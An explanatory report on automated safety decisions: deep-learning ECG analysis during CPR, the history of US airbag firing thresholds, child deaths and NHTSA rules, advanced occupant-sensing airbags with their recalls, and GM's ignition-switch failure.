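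Neural networks may help more during chest compressions, which distort the heart trace too much for simpler methods. *Deep Learning Strategy for Sliding ECG Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* tested a network on five-second segments of heart trace. With compressions throughout, the network detected 87.8% of fibrillation and correctly advised against a shock in 90.6% of cases with no electrical activity, missing both targets. When the segment included a pause of between one and two seconds, it met the targets for fibrillation and for all the non-shockable rhythms tested. That pause is much shorter than the one many AEDs need.

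Another approach leaves the decision to an approved algorithm. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal Prior to AED Shock* describes a network that removes the artefact from the trace and passes the result to the algorithm in Defibtech's AEDs. That algorithm was approved on traces the network had not altered, so its record doesn't automatically apply to the altered ones. The researchers counted a case as indeterminate when two successive classifications disagreed, and left it out of the sensitivity and specificity. This makes the scores look better, because the hardest cases are likely to be among those left out. An AED on a real patient would still have to act in those cases, for example by asking the rescuer to pause compressions so that it could analyse a clean trace.

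## The first airbags: a mandate, one size of test dummy and the deaths of children

An AED can spend several seconds on a heart rhythm and check it again before delivering a shock, but an airbag control module has a few hundredths of a second to decide whether to fire the airbag and can't undo it afterward.

### How a car decides to fire

Sensors measure the car's deceleration throughout a crash. The airbag's control module uses the first few readings to estimate how severe the crash will be, and it fires the airbag if the estimate is above a threshold. Engineers usually express severity as the speed the car loses. Some early airbags had mechanical sensors, in which a sharp deceleration moved a small weight and closed a switch.

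In practice the threshold is a range. In January 1997 NHTSA said that a typical American airbag should stay folded below 9 mph (its no-fire threshold) and inflate above 14 mph (its always-fire threshold). In the grey zone between those speeds, it may or may not fire. This is partly because components vary, and partly because makers deliberately tune the airbag to treat some crashes differently even if the car loses the same speed in each.

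Engineers call the record of deceleration over time the crash pulse. A car that hits a concrete wall has a short, hard pulse, while one that hits a parked car has a longer, softer pulse because the parked car crumples and rolls away. Small cars tend to have harder pulses than large ones.

A laboratory test that NHTSA adopted in 1997 shows how early the module must decide. The test imitates a 30 mph crash with a deceleration that rises smoothly to 17.2 g and falls back to zero over 125 milliseconds. For a pulse of this shape, which is half of a sine wave, the speed lost after *t* milliseconds is:

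(*V*/2) × [1 − cos(π*t*/*T*)]

Here *V* is the total speed lost and *T* is the length of the pulse. The laboratory fires the airbag about 20 milliseconds after the start, which NHTSA considered typical of a crash into a rigid barrier. By then the car has lost only about 2 of its 30 mph. An unbelted driver has moved less than a centimetre towards the steering wheel but will have moved about 30 centimetres by 80 milliseconds, so the module has to predict the rest of the crash from how it begins.

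The speed a car loses in the first moments of a crash can be a misleading sign of how severe the crash will be. Suppose one car loses 9 mph against a wall in 80 milliseconds, and another loses 25 mph against something softer in 170 milliseconds. By the same formula, after 20 milliseconds the car in the minor crash has lost 1.3 mph and the car in the serious crash only 0.8 mph. A module that relied only on the speed lost so far would fire the airbag in the minor crash and not in the serious one.

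Waiting for more readings improves the estimate but leaves less room for the bag to inflate. In 1998 NHTSA reported that in crashes with soft pulses, some airbags fired late, after short drivers had hit the steering wheel, even when they wore seat belts. An airbag that fires that late cannot cushion the driver and may cause further injury.

### Why an airbag can kill

An airbag has to fill before the occupant reaches it, so it inflates violently. Once it is full, vents let the gas out as the person sinks in, cushioning the impact. The force is greatest in the first few inches of the bag's expansion. The bag can kill a person who is touching the cover, either as it bursts through or as the fabric wraps around the head and keeps expanding.

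Safety engineers call someone this close to the airbag an out-of-position occupant. A baby in a rear-facing seat on the passenger side is always in this position, with its head next to the dashboard. An unbelted older child can be thrown forward into the same position when the driver brakes hard just before a crash. The typical American module of the early 1990s fired according to what was happening to the car, regardless of who was in the seat.

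### From the first notice to the mandate

NHTSA issued its first notice on airbags in 1969. It wanted cars to have automatic restraints, such as airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves, which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything.

NHTSA once considered regulating when an airbag should fire. In 1970 it proposed a rule that would have barred airbags from firing when a car hit a fixed barrier at less than 15 mph. Carmakers objected, and in 1971 the agency dropped the idea because it preferred to leave carmakers free to design their systems for all speeds.

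The agency then required automatic restraints in all cars from the 1976 model year, but had to postpone the requirement after the court in the *Chrysler* case rejected its crash-test dummy. Early in 1977 the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, instead negotiated contracts under which carmakers would sell 500,000 cars with automatic restraints, probably airbags, as a field test. Within months the department abandoned the test and ordered automatic restraints in all cars, phased in from the 1983 model year.

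NHTSA rescinded that order in 1981. Carmakers had planned to comply largely with automatic belts that people could detach, and the agency said it could not find that these would bring more than minimal benefits. The insurer State Farm challenged the decision, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court held that it was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agency had not given adequate reasons for it. The justices unanimously agreed that the weakness of detachable belts was at most a reason to prohibit those belts. The Court said NHTSA should also have considered requiring airbags or belts that people could not detach. *State Farm* made it hard to withdraw a safety rule without adequate reasons, though it did not order the agency to mandate airbags.

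In 1984 the department again required automatic protection, phased in from the 1987 model year, and again let carmakers choose the method. Only 12.5% of occupants wore seat belts at the time, and just one state required everyone to do so. The rule gave carmakers extra credit for fitting airbags during the phase-in. Buyers liked them, and by the early 1990s many models had them. In 1991 Congress removed the choice by requiring airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later. NHTSA issued the implementing rule in 1993.

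### One size of dummy, at up to 30 mph

Under Standard 208, a car had to hit a rigid barrier at any speed up to 30 mph, and at angles of up to 30 degrees, without measurements from the front-seat dummies exceeding set limits. For example, chest acceleration could not exceed 60 g for longer than 3 milliseconds. The car had to pass both with the dummies belted and with them unbelted.

Because makers certified their own cars, NHTSA never reviewed the algorithm that decided when to fire the airbag. The standard did not set a firing speed either. The agency believed that most cars could pass the unbelted test without an airbag at speeds as high as 16 mph, so makers were largely free to choose the firing threshold.

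Each dummy represented a man 5 feet 8 inches tall who weighed 172 pounds and was sitting properly. The unbelted test had the most influence on the airbag's force. An airbag mainly has to slow a belted man's head and upper body, but it has to stop much more of an unbelted man before he hits the steering wheel or dashboard. Makers therefore used powerful inflators and stiff bags with small vents. Small cars needed the most forceful airbags because they slowed more abruptly in a crash.

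The barrier test could reveal an airbag that failed to protect a man in a serious crash, but the standard had no test for an airbag that fired when it shouldn't, such as in a minor collision while a child was against the dashboard. A maker that spent money on protecting that child did no better in the test.

Carmakers and NHTSA later disagreed about who was to blame. The American Automobile Manufacturers Association argued that the unbelted test "directly dictates the level of the air bag's inflator power". NHTSA replied that makers had always been free to fit two-stage inflators, which use less force in a mild crash, or sensors that switch the airbag off for a child. Both had a point, because an inflator with only one level of force had to be strong enough for the 30 mph test, but the test did not require that kind of inflator. NHTSA thought that some airbags might need weakening by 10%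 and others by 60% to reduce the risk to children significantly. Differences between cars may explain part of that range, but some makers had probably chosen gentler designs than others.

European carmakers could generally assume that people wore seat belts, and designed smaller airbags to work with the belts. Mercedes-Benz told NHTSA that its airbags fired at 12 mph for an unbelted occupant and 18 mph for a belted one, and did not fire for an empty seat. Even with this design, the airbag fired at the lower speed for an unbelted child.

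The best evidence on gentler airbags came from Australia, where more than 95% of people wore belts. Holden, a General Motors brand, designed the airbags in its Commodore for belted occupants and set the deployment thresholds at 12.4 and 17.4 mph. The airbags reduced moderate or worse injuries to drivers by 39% compared with belts alone, while American airbags reduced them by 22%. The Australian sample was small, and NHTSA could not separate the effect of the weaker inflator from that of the higher threshold.

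The comparison also leaves out people who didn't wear seat belts, the group American regulators had wanted airbags to protect. NHTSA estimated that 72% of the people airbags had saved by 2000 were unbelted. A Holden-type airbag would probably have saved fewer of them.

### Early warnings about children

At NHTSA's first public meeting on automatic restraints, in 1969, carmakers said that airbags could kill people. In the 1970s several carmakers tested inflators with more than one level of force for children close to the dashboard, and reported good results. The 1977 rule discussed the risk to out-of-position occupants at length. In 1981 Minicars, a research contractor, told NHTSA that it had successfully built and tested two-stage inflators designed to avoid harming children close to the dashboard.

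The department was more candid in the analysis that accompanied the 1984 rule, acknowledging that a few children might face more danger from the airbag than from the crash. It compared airbags to a life-saving drug with side effects. It listed possible remedies, including sensors for an occupant's size, weight and position, and said it could not be certain that airbags would "never cause injury or death to a child".

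In 1987 Ford asked for more time to develop passenger airbags because it was worried about children who were standing up or thrown forward by braking. It expected to solve the problem if it could proceed gradually. NHTSA agreed to delay the requirement for automatic protection on the passenger side in cars that had a driver's airbag.

NHTSA's reasons for not requiring a remedy were defensible in 1984. It expected few injuries and large benefits. Nearly every state had passed a law on child seats, so the agency assumed that fewer children would be out of position. Makers also had little experience with the proposed remedies, which was one of the department's reasons for not making airbags compulsory. NHTSA left makers free to develop the remedies, and most did not introduce them until the late 1990s.

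That reasoning became much weaker in 1991, when Congress made airbags compulsory. NHTSA's 1993 rule still permitted the safer technology without requiring it, and the agency did not add a test with a child dummy. The rule did require warning labels, so the agency was relying on parents to protect their children from a danger it had known about for many years.

The deaths were also too rare to show up quickly. In *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (2006), Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, counted 65 children killed by airbags over 73 million vehicle-years from 1990 to 1997. At that rate, if all 500,000 cars in the abandoned field test had been fitted with passenger airbags, the airbags would have killed about two children in five years. Two deaths would have been too few to estimate the risk reliably, but investigators could have worked out how each child died.

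The evidence that passenger airbags could kill children came after the airbags had become common. Makers produced 421,000 vehicles with passenger airbags for the 1992 model year and nearly 9 million for 1995. The airbags killed one child in 1993, five in 1994, eight in 1995 and 18 in the first eleven months of 1996. By then makers had built about 27 million vehicles with passenger airbags.

### Lives saved and lives lost

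In its totals for early 2000, NHTSA attributed 158 deaths to airbags and credited them with saving 5,303 lives. The breakdown by seat shows that airbags had a much better record for drivers than for front passengers.

| | Drivers | Front passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimated lives saved** | 4,496 | 807 |
| **Confirmed deaths caused by airbags** | 60 | 98 (92 children and 6 adults) |
| **Lives saved for each death** | About 75 | About 8 |

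The driver's ratio may be too favourable, because NHTSA lacked the resources to investigate every adult death in a car with an airbag. The passenger's ratio is worse partly because most of the passengers who died were children, and partly because the passenger seat is often empty, so an airbag there can save fewer people.

Airbags were worse for children than even a ratio of eight to one suggests. Kahane examined deaths in frontal crashes between 1990 and 2003 among people sitting behind airbags of the original design. He counted the deaths that an airbag caused in low- or moderate-speed crashes that the person would otherwise have survived.

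| Who died | All deaths in frontal crashes | Caused by the airbag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Infants under 1** | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| **Children aged 1–5** | 158 | 80 | 51% |
| **Children aged 6–10** | 117 | 37 | 32% |
| **Children aged 11–12** | 34 | 2 | 6% |
| **Passengers aged 13 and over** | 3,899 | 9 | 0.2% |
| **Drivers** | 29,361 | 78 | 0.3% |

Earlier statistical studies had found that airbags significantly increased the overall risk of death for children up to 12. Teenagers and adults benefited from them. A regulator that considered only total lives saved would have judged passenger airbags a success.

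Of the 92 children in NHTSA's count, 18 were infants in rear-facing seats. Nearly all of the 74 older children were unrestrained or wearing a restraint incorrectly. By late 1996 the agency had estimated the speed lost in 24 of the crashes that killed children. It was 15 mph or less in 20 of them, including eight where it was 10 mph or less, near the bottom of the typical grey zone. An airbag with Mercedes's higher threshold would probably not have deployed in most of these crashes.

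NHTSA later called its case-by-case investigations of these deaths "a model for future corrective action" in the subtitle of *Special Crash Investigations* (2010). The investigations identified the cause with unusual clarity, but people had been predicting such deaths since 1969.

### Labels, back seats and switches

In 1991, before any infant had died, NHTSA warned owners not to put a rear-facing child seat in front of an airbag. It required labels on sun visors from 1993 and on child seats from 1994. In October 1995, after several deaths, the agency extended its warning to older children and unrestrained adults. New labels with brighter colours and graphics followed a year later. NHTSA also campaigned for children to ride in the back and advised drivers to sit at least 10 inches from the airbag.

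Other measures let people turn airbags off themselves. From 1995 carmakers could fit a manual switch for the passenger airbag in vehicles without a back seat large enough for a rear-facing child seat. From late 1997 dealers could install switches for other owners if NHTSA authorised it. A parent could see that a baby was in the front seat, which the airbag's control module could not detect, but had to remember to set the switch correctly on every trip.

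Some campaigners wanted airbags to fire only in more severe crashes. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA in 1996 to prohibit airbags from firing in crashes where the car lost less than 12 mph. The Parents' Coalition for Air Bag Warnings argued that low firing thresholds were the central cause of the deaths.

NHTSA agreed that a moderately higher threshold for firing could save many children but did not require one. Raising the threshold on a mechanical sensor could delay the signal to fire, so the airbag would have less time to inflate and might need even more force. The agency thought switching every model to electronic sensors would take at least two years, whereas makers could begin introducing weaker airbags within six to nine months. NHTSA also feared that a mandatory minimum threshold would discourage two-stage airbags, which might fire gently at low speeds.

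### The 1997 rule

Carmakers said they could not weaken all of their airbags and still pass the unbelted barrier test, so in March 1997 NHTSA temporarily let them use a sled test instead. In this test, a laboratory mounts the car on a sled and subjects it to a standard crash pulse.

The carmakers' association had first proposed a gentler pulse, lasting 143 milliseconds. NHTSA tried it on a 1993 Ford Taurus with unbelted dummies and no working airbags, and the dummies stayed within the injury limits. The test was too easy, because a car could pass it without an airbag. The association then suggested the 125-millisecond pulse along with limits on neck injury, and the agency adopted both.

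The sled test let makers certify redesigned airbags more quickly, but it no longer covered the decision to fire. The car did not hit anything, and the laboratory fired the airbag at a set time, so a car with badly tuned sensors could pass. Cars still had to pass the test with belted dummies in a real barrier crash.

NHTSA expected some people to die because their airbags were weaker. It projected that, without changes in design or behaviour, airbags would kill 140 children over the lifetime of a single model year's vehicles. If makers weakened their airbags by up to 35%, 47 of those children would live. But the weaker airbags would save between 34 and 280 fewer unbelted teenage and adult passengers, and between 16 and 151 fewer drivers. They would also kill fewer adults, which would offset some of these losses.

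At the upper end of these estimates, NHTSA was willing to forgo saving about six older passengers for each child it spared. It argued that a safety device should not kill significant numbers of people in crashes they would otherwise have survived without serious injury. Young children also depended on other people to protect them, whereas adults could fasten their own belts. The agency feared that the public would reject airbags altogether if they kept killing children. Of the two errors, it gave more weight to a wrong action that caused a death than to a failure to prevent one.

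The Center for Auto Safety and the Parents' Coalition opposed the rule, arguing that more adults would die and that higher thresholds could protect children without those added deaths. Carmakers thought NHTSA had exaggerated the danger to adults.

### What the weaker airbags achieved

Manufacturers used the sled test for almost all new models by the start of the 1999 model year. According to NHTSA, confirmed deaths caused by airbags fell from 53 in 1997 to 38 in 1998, 21 in 1999 and 11 in 2000, although more cars had airbags each year. Parents were also moving young children out of the front seat. In cars with passenger airbags, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back rose from about 70% in 1995 to about 90% in 1999.

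Kahane compared deaths with old and new airbags over the same calendar years to separate the effect of the redesign from that of changing habits. The comparison covered children up to 12 killed in low- and moderate-speed crashes.

| Airbags | Years | Children killed by airbags | Deaths per billion vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original design** | 1990–1997 | 65 | 887 |
| **Original design** | 1998–2003 | 75 | 353 |
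| **Certified with the sled test** | 1998–2003 | 15 | 62 |

The death rate in cars with the original airbags fell by 60% between the two periods, probably because more children were riding in the back or wearing restraints. In the later period, the rate in cars with redesigned airbags, certified with the sled test, was 83% lower than in cars with the original ones. Together, safer habits and redesigned airbags reduced the rate by 93%.

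Children in the front seat also had a 45% lower overall risk of dying in a frontal crash with the new airbags than with the old ones. For drivers and passengers aged 13 and over, the risk did not change significantly, even if they were unbelted. The large losses that NHTSA had feared did not appear, though this result can't rule out a small loss in the most severe crashes.

The 83% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 15 deaths in the newer cars. A rough calculation puts the true reduction between 70% and 90%. Families with newer cars may also have been more careful about where their children sat.

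The comparison does not isolate the effect of weaker inflators either. Where NHTSA had full information, makers had weakened only 70% of the passenger airbags certified with the sled test, and had substantially redesigned another 11% in other ways. The average peak pressure of passenger airbags fell by 13%. Changes in how makers folded, positioned and inflated the bags may account for much of the improvement. There is strong evidence that the redesign as a whole saved children, but weaker evidence about how much reducing the force contributed.

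The new airbags still deployed when a child was in front of them, but they were less dangerous. NHTSA had intended the sled test to expire in September 2001, but in 1998 Congress kept the test in force until the agency issued a rule on more advanced airbags, which it did in 2000.

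## Advanced airbags: requiring the car to sense who is in the seat

In 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule that would improve protection for people of all sizes, whether or not they wore seat belts, and minimise the danger from the airbags themselves. NHTSA issued the rule in May 2000. Carmakers had to start phasing in "advanced" airbags in September 2003 and fit them to all new cars and light trucks by September 2006.

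Standard 208 had relied on a single crash-test dummy, which represented a mid-sized man. The rule added dummies representing a one-year-old, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman of 110 pounds. NHTSA specified which people an airbag had to protect or avoid hurting, but still let carmakers choose the technology.

### Switching the airbag off or firing it gently

A carmaker could protect children in the front passenger seat in two main ways. It could fit sensors that switch the airbag off when a child is present (suppression), or design an airbag gentle enough not to seriously injure a child who is right up against it (low-risk deployment). It could also combine the two or use different ones for different ages. The driver's airbag had to be gentle enough to pass a test in which the dummy representing a small woman rested against the steering wheel as the airbag fired.

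In the suppression tests, a technician puts a child dummy in the seat of a stationary car and checks, usually by looking at a light, that the airbag is off. The one-year-old dummy sits in child seats from a list in the standard, with the car's seat fully back, halfway and fully forward. In some tests the child seat is unbelted, because some parents forget the belt, and in others the technician tightens the belt to up to 30 pounds of tension. The dummies of older children also sit directly on the car's seat, in positions a restless child might take.

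The small woman's dummy then takes the child's place, and the airbag must be on. The suppression tests therefore catch both an airbag that stays on for a child and one that turns off for a small woman. Without the second check, a maker could pass by switching the airbag off for nearly everyone.

Dummies were imperfect for testing these sensors because their designers had not tried to reproduce how a sitting person's weight presses on a cushion. In 1999, NHTSA therefore proposed letting carmakers test with real children and small women, with the airbag disabled, and the final rule allowed it. Toyota and General Motors complained that the proposed combinations of seats and positions could require 40,000 tests. The agency considered this a severe exaggeration but reduced the number of seat positions to three.

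The tests for low-risk deployment do fire the airbag. A technician places a dummy representing a three- or six-year-old child with its chest on the dashboard, and in a second test with its head there. In both tests, the forces on the dummy must stay within set limits. Many advanced airbags have two levels of force, and these tests use whichever would fire in a crash at 16 mph or less. The requirement for babies is much stricter and covers every level that could fire in a crash at up to 40 mph, because a baby in a rear-facing seat is always out of position.

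The rule also allowed a third approach, in which sensors track a passenger during the crash and switch the airbag off if the person gets too close. NHTSA had no workable test for this and invited makers to propose one. By 2024 no maker had tried to certify a car this way, according to NHTSA.

*Evaluation of the Certified-Advanced Air Bags* (Greenwell, 2013) reports that most makers chose suppression. Toyota pointed out at the time that suppression doesn't protect a child sitting on an adult's lap, because the sensors register an adult's weight and leave the airbag on. A gentle airbag might spare the child.

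DaimlerChrysler and the sensor supplier IEE favoured electronic tags in child seats, which Mercedes already used. IEE argued that detecting a tag was considerably more reliable than inferring what was on the seat. NHTSA accepted that this might be true, but would not rely on tags alone because they can't protect a child whose seat lacks one.

### How the car tells a child from an adult

An occupant classification system uses seat sensors and software to judge who or what is in the seat. The simplest kind measures weight. The 1999 Hyundai Sonata kept the passenger airbag off unless the seat held more than 66 pounds. The 2000 Cadillac Seville also measured the pattern of pressure, since a person's hips and thighs press on a cushion differently from the hard base of a child seat. Some systems also measure belt tension, because a very tight belt is usually holding a child seat.

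In the easy cases, weight alone is enough to tell a child from an adult. The six-year-old dummy weighs 51.6 pounds and a booster seat of the period generally weighed no more than 9.9, so together they generally put at most 61.5 pounds on the cushion. The small woman weighs 110 pounds, which leaves a wide range for the threshold.

A heavier child seat with a tight belt can close that gap. Suppose a 40-pound child is in a 25-pound seat, and a parent has tightened the belt to 30 pounds of tension. The belt pulls down on both sides of the child seat, so it can add up to 60 pounds to the load. The cushion may then register as much as 125 pounds. The small woman registers less than 110 pounds because some of her weight rests on her feet, so no weight threshold can switch the airbag off for this child and leave it on for her.

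The other sensors can help distinguish a child seat from a person. A load of 125 pounds with 30 pounds of belt tension and a hard-edged pressure pattern is probably a child seat, while a load of 95 pounds with a slack belt and a rounded pattern is probably a person. TRW, an airbag supplier, had warned NHTSA that child seats and belt loads complicated the "seemingly trivial" task of telling a child from an adult.

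NHTSA had no suitable dummy for children between seven and twelve, many of whom weigh more than the six-year-old dummy but less than the small-woman dummy. Carmakers can decide what the airbag does in this weight range. The airbag might therefore be active for an 80-pound child in one car and off in another, and both cars would comply.

### Late firing and low thresholds

Two other provisions dealt with the decision to fire. The first was a new crash test to catch airbags that fire too late. Transport Canada, Canada's transport department, had been driving cars into a crushable barrier that overlapped only 40% of the car's front. This produces a soft crash pulse, which had made some airbags fire late. At 25 mph, the dummy was sometimes already against the steering wheel when the airbag fired. NHTSA adopted the test at speeds up to 25 mph, using belted dummies the size of a small woman.

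Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, thought that speed was too easy a test and wanted 40 mph. A faster crash is harder on the car's structure but easier for the module to detect. When NHTSA ran the test at 35 mph, the airbags fired significantly sooner than at 25 mph.

Two objections were harder to answer. The supplier Delphi pointed out that an airbag with a high deployment threshold might not fire at 25 mph, in which case the test could not measure its timing. NHTSA conceded this but said the vast majority of airbags fired slightly below that speed. The Center for Auto Safety feared that carmakers would add crash sensors only on the driver's side, the only side struck in the test. The agency kept the test to that side and said it would watch for such designs.

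The second provision set a minimum speed of 20 mph for the barrier test with unbelted dummies. Cars had previously had to pass at any speed up to 30 mph, and NHTSA wanted to stop giving manufacturers a reason to fire airbags even in mild crashes.

The agency had first proposed 18 mph as both the minimum speed for this test and the maximum for the gentle-firing tests. Carmakers objected that an airbag with two levels of force would then have to switch from gentle to strong at exactly 18 mph, which no crash sensor could do reliably. The final rule set the minimum for this test at 20 mph and the maximum for the gentle-firing tests at 16 mph, so either level may fire between those speeds.

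Delphi opposed any minimum speed for airbag deployment. It argued that unbelted people can suffer serious neck injuries in crashes at 10 to 14 mph if no airbag fires, and that gentle airbags should make low thresholds safe. NHTSA replied that cars still had to protect belted dummies at every speed from zero up, but this did not address Delphi's concern about unbelted people.

### The dispute over 25 or 30 mph

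The fiercest argument was about the top speed for the same unbelted test. Public Citizen, Consumers Union, the Center for Auto Safety and a parents' group wanted to return to 30 mph, the top speed before the sled test. All the carmakers and airbag suppliers wanted 25 mph. So did the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers.

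The consumer groups had strong evidence. About half of deaths in frontal crashes happened in crashes more severe than hitting a barrier at 30 mph. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 30 mph has 44% more than one at 25 mph. NHTSA estimated that airbags built to only just pass at 25 mph could lead to between 248 and 413 more deaths each year. General Motors had said in the 1980s that it could pass an unbelted test at 25 mph with a padded interior and no airbag.

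Testing at 30 mph also did not seem to require a return to the violent airbags of the early 1990s. NHTSA had crashed 13 recent models at that speed with a dummy representing a mid-sized man, and 11 passed.

The carmakers' best argument was that they now had to protect small women as well as men. An unbelted man needs a deep airbag to stop him in a 30 mph crash, but a deep airbag can injure a small woman whose seat is fully forward. In one NHTSA test of a Toyota pickup, the dummy representing a small woman scored 2.65 on a neck injury measure with a limit of 1. The agency tested four models at 30 mph with both dummies, and two passed. Consumers Union took this as proof that engineers could protect both occupants, while the carmakers thought it showed how hard that was.

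The Insurance Institute said it knew of no survivable crash in which someone had died because an airbag was too weak. It concluded that the airbag was the most likely source of the fatal injuries in about 15% of frontal-crash deaths among drivers with airbags, including some in high-speed crashes. Carmakers added that NHTSA had predicted the switch to the sled test would cause up to 1,250 deaths, and that these deaths had not occurred.

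NHTSA had at first been inclined to start at 25 mph and return to 30 later. It agreed with the consumer groups that 30 mph would not force makers to strengthen airbags in general. But it could not predict how quickly the new technology would mature, so it chose to favour the people airbags had been killing and set the limit at 25 mph as an interim measure. It also raised the speed for belted dummies from 30 to 35 mph, at first only for the male dummy. An amendment in 2006 did the same for the small female dummy, as Hollowell recounts in a 2024 history of the programme.

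Consumer groups objected that NHTSA was relying on an unenforceable promise by carmakers not to weaken their airbags further. The agency answered that weaker airbags would save carmakers almost no money and would do badly in the 35 mph belted test. The agency's judgment was reasonable, and the evidence on drivers since then mostly supports it.

In 2010, researchers at the Insurance Institute reported, from a study of 644 front-seat deaths in cars with advanced airbags, that drivers with these airbags had a higher death rate than those with the previous generation. Greenwell repeated the comparison with 2,573 such deaths and found that drivers' risk in frontal crashes was 4% lower with advanced airbags, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither study can show whether a limit of 30 mph would have saved more people, because there was no comparison group of cars with advanced airbags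 certified at that speed.

### What happened to the deaths

NHTSA estimated in 2000 that perfectly reliable suppression and low-risk deployment would have prevented 95% of the known airbag deaths in low-speed crashes. Its investigators later looked for such deaths among children in crashes from 2004 to 2011 involving cars from model years 2002 to 2009. They found one, in a 2003 Jeep whose airbag met the older sled test, and Greenwell reports none caused by an advanced airbag.

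It is less clear how much of this is due to the sensors. The table shows how often children aged 12 and under died in the front passenger seat in frontal crashes, whether or not the airbag killed them.

| Airbags | Deaths per billion vehicle-years |
|---|---|
| **Original design, 1998–2004** | 992 |
| **Certified with the sled test** | 218 |
| **Advanced** | 207 |

Nearly all of the decline came before carmakers certified their cars to the new rule. The last two figures are based on only 15 and 12 deaths, so the difference between them means little.

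The comparison probably understates the benefit of sensing. Many cars in the middle group already had some advanced features, such as seat weight sensors or airbags that could inflate with two levels of force, because carmakers introduced them before they were required. Greenwell therefore measured the effect of certification more than that of the technology.

The investigators' count is slightly more informative. The advanced cars in Greenwell's sample had accumulated about 58 million vehicle-years. Kahane had found that the first sled-certified airbags killed 62 children per billion vehicle-years, and at that rate the advanced ones would have killed three or four. If that rate still held, the chance of finding no deaths would be only about 3%. But the sled-certified cars in the sample had at most one such death in 69 million vehicle-years, whereas that rate would have produced about four.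 The danger had evidently fallen in both groups. Greenwell also suspected that people had become less likely to report these crashes as they grew rare.

Children's move to the back seat explains much of the earlier decline, but not the difference between these two groups of cars. Greenwell examined police reports of crashes in six states and found no sign that parents had started to trust the new airbags and move children forward. In the six states combined, about 14% of the children in each group of cars were in the front seat. Safer seating and redesigned airbags had already reduced the risk, and sensors probably removed much of what remained for children who still rode in front.

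Crash records do not reliably show how often the sensors misclassify who is in the seat. The national database of fatal crashes does not record a child's weight, and its entries on whether an airbag fired are not fully reliable. One entry describes a two-year-old who died in a child seat in a 2003 Chevrolet pickup whose advanced airbag reportedly fired. The entry does not show why it fired. The airbag may have made no difference, because the crash involved a heavy truck and also killed the driver.

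Hollowell, a retired NHTSA research director who won a departmental award for work on advanced airbags, credits the agency and its partners with solving the problem. This is nearly true for young children, but the sensors also fail, and many of these failures leave adults without an airbag.

### When classification fails

Nissan has had the largest recalls of this kind. In 2014 it recalled about 990,000 vehicles in the United States because the software could classify the passenger seat as empty when an adult was in it and switch the airbag off. Nissan said that an unusual posture, or engine vibration at idle just as someone sat down, could contribute to the error. Dealers updated the software. In 2016 Nissan recalled about 3.2 million more vehicles because the system could classify an adult as a child or the occupied seat as empty.

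Toyota's and Honda's recalls involved faulty hardware. In December 2023 Toyota recalled about a million vehicles in the United States because badly made seat sensors could short-circuit, so the airbag might not fire when it should. Two months later Honda recalled about 750,000 because a component in the seat weight sensor could crack and short-circuit, which might leave the airbag on when a child was in the seat. A supplier had temporarily changed the material of the sensor's circuit board without checking the substitute well enough.

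The suppression tests were unlikely to catch any of these faults. They check a new, stationary car with a dummy or a volunteer in a prescribed position. They do not reproduce vibration at the moment someone sits down, or years of strain on a circuit board. Because classification happens before the crash, it has one safeguard that the decision to fire lacks. A dashboard light shows when the passenger airbag is off, so an adult passenger who notices the light can move to another seat.

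### A test that went out of date

The quality of the suppression tests depends on the list of child seats they use. By 2024, NHTSA had not revised that list since 2008. Manufacturers had discontinued many of the seats on it, and testing laboratories had to search for second-hand ones.

Child seats had also become heavier. NHTSA warned that sensors might mistake a heavy seat with a child in it for an adult, as in the example of the 125-pound load. The agency was not testing many of these heavier seats, so a car could pass every test and still make this mistake with seats that parents were buying. NHTSA expects carmakers to test more seats than the list includes, but the standard doesn't require it.

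In August 2024 the agency replaced every seat on the list. The 20 new seats include heavy models and some with unusually shaped bases, which some sensors have difficulty recognising. Others have handles and sunshades that can cause errors in camera-based systems. Carmakers had to certify 40% of their vehicles using the new list from September 2025 and all of them from September 2026.

The law requires objective tests, which makes this kind of ageing hard to avoid. Two laboratories can get the same result only if they use the same child seats, so the standard has to name particular products, and manufacturers keep replacing those. NHTSA proposed 18 new seats in October 2020. By the time it issued the final rule less than four years later, it had to replace six of them, in several cases because the manufacturer no longer listed the model.

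## Airbags that failed to fire: General Motors in 2014 and 2016

An airbag can stay folded in a serious crash even if the car has classified its occupants correctly and has a sound firing algorithm. In 2014 General Motors recalled cars whose ignition switch could cut power to the airbags. In 2016 it recalled millions more because a software test could stop the airbags from firing. NHTSA also spent more than five years investigating control modules that an electrical surge could destroy during a crash. Takata's exploding inflators, which led to the largest recall in automotive history, had a chemical fault rather than an error in the decision to fire.

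### A key that slipped out of position

When a car's key is in the Run position, the engine and the electrical systems have power. In the Accessory position, the radio works but the engine is off. The ignition switch's resistance to turning, called its torque, keeps the key in Run. In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related models, the torque was so low that a knee brushing the key ring or a jolt from a pothole could turn the key to Accessory. A heavy key ring made this more likely.

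The engine then stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes, which made a crash more likely. The airbag system also lost power, so the airbags did not fire if the car crashed.

The switch went into production in 2002. The engineer in charge had approved it even though tests of a prototype showed that its torque was below GM's own specification, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). In 2004 a Cobalt stalled on GM's test track when the driver's knee grazed the key fob, according to *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (MPR News, 2014).

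GM later asked the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a notice that GM sent to dealers, but not to customers, in February 2005. In it, GM asked dealers to advise customers to take unessential items off their key rings. The next month, engineers presented two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM rejected a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

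Ignorance explains part of this. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not know its airbags would fail with the ignition switch in Accessory. They did not consider a stall a safety problem, so they debated whether a fix was worth the cost.

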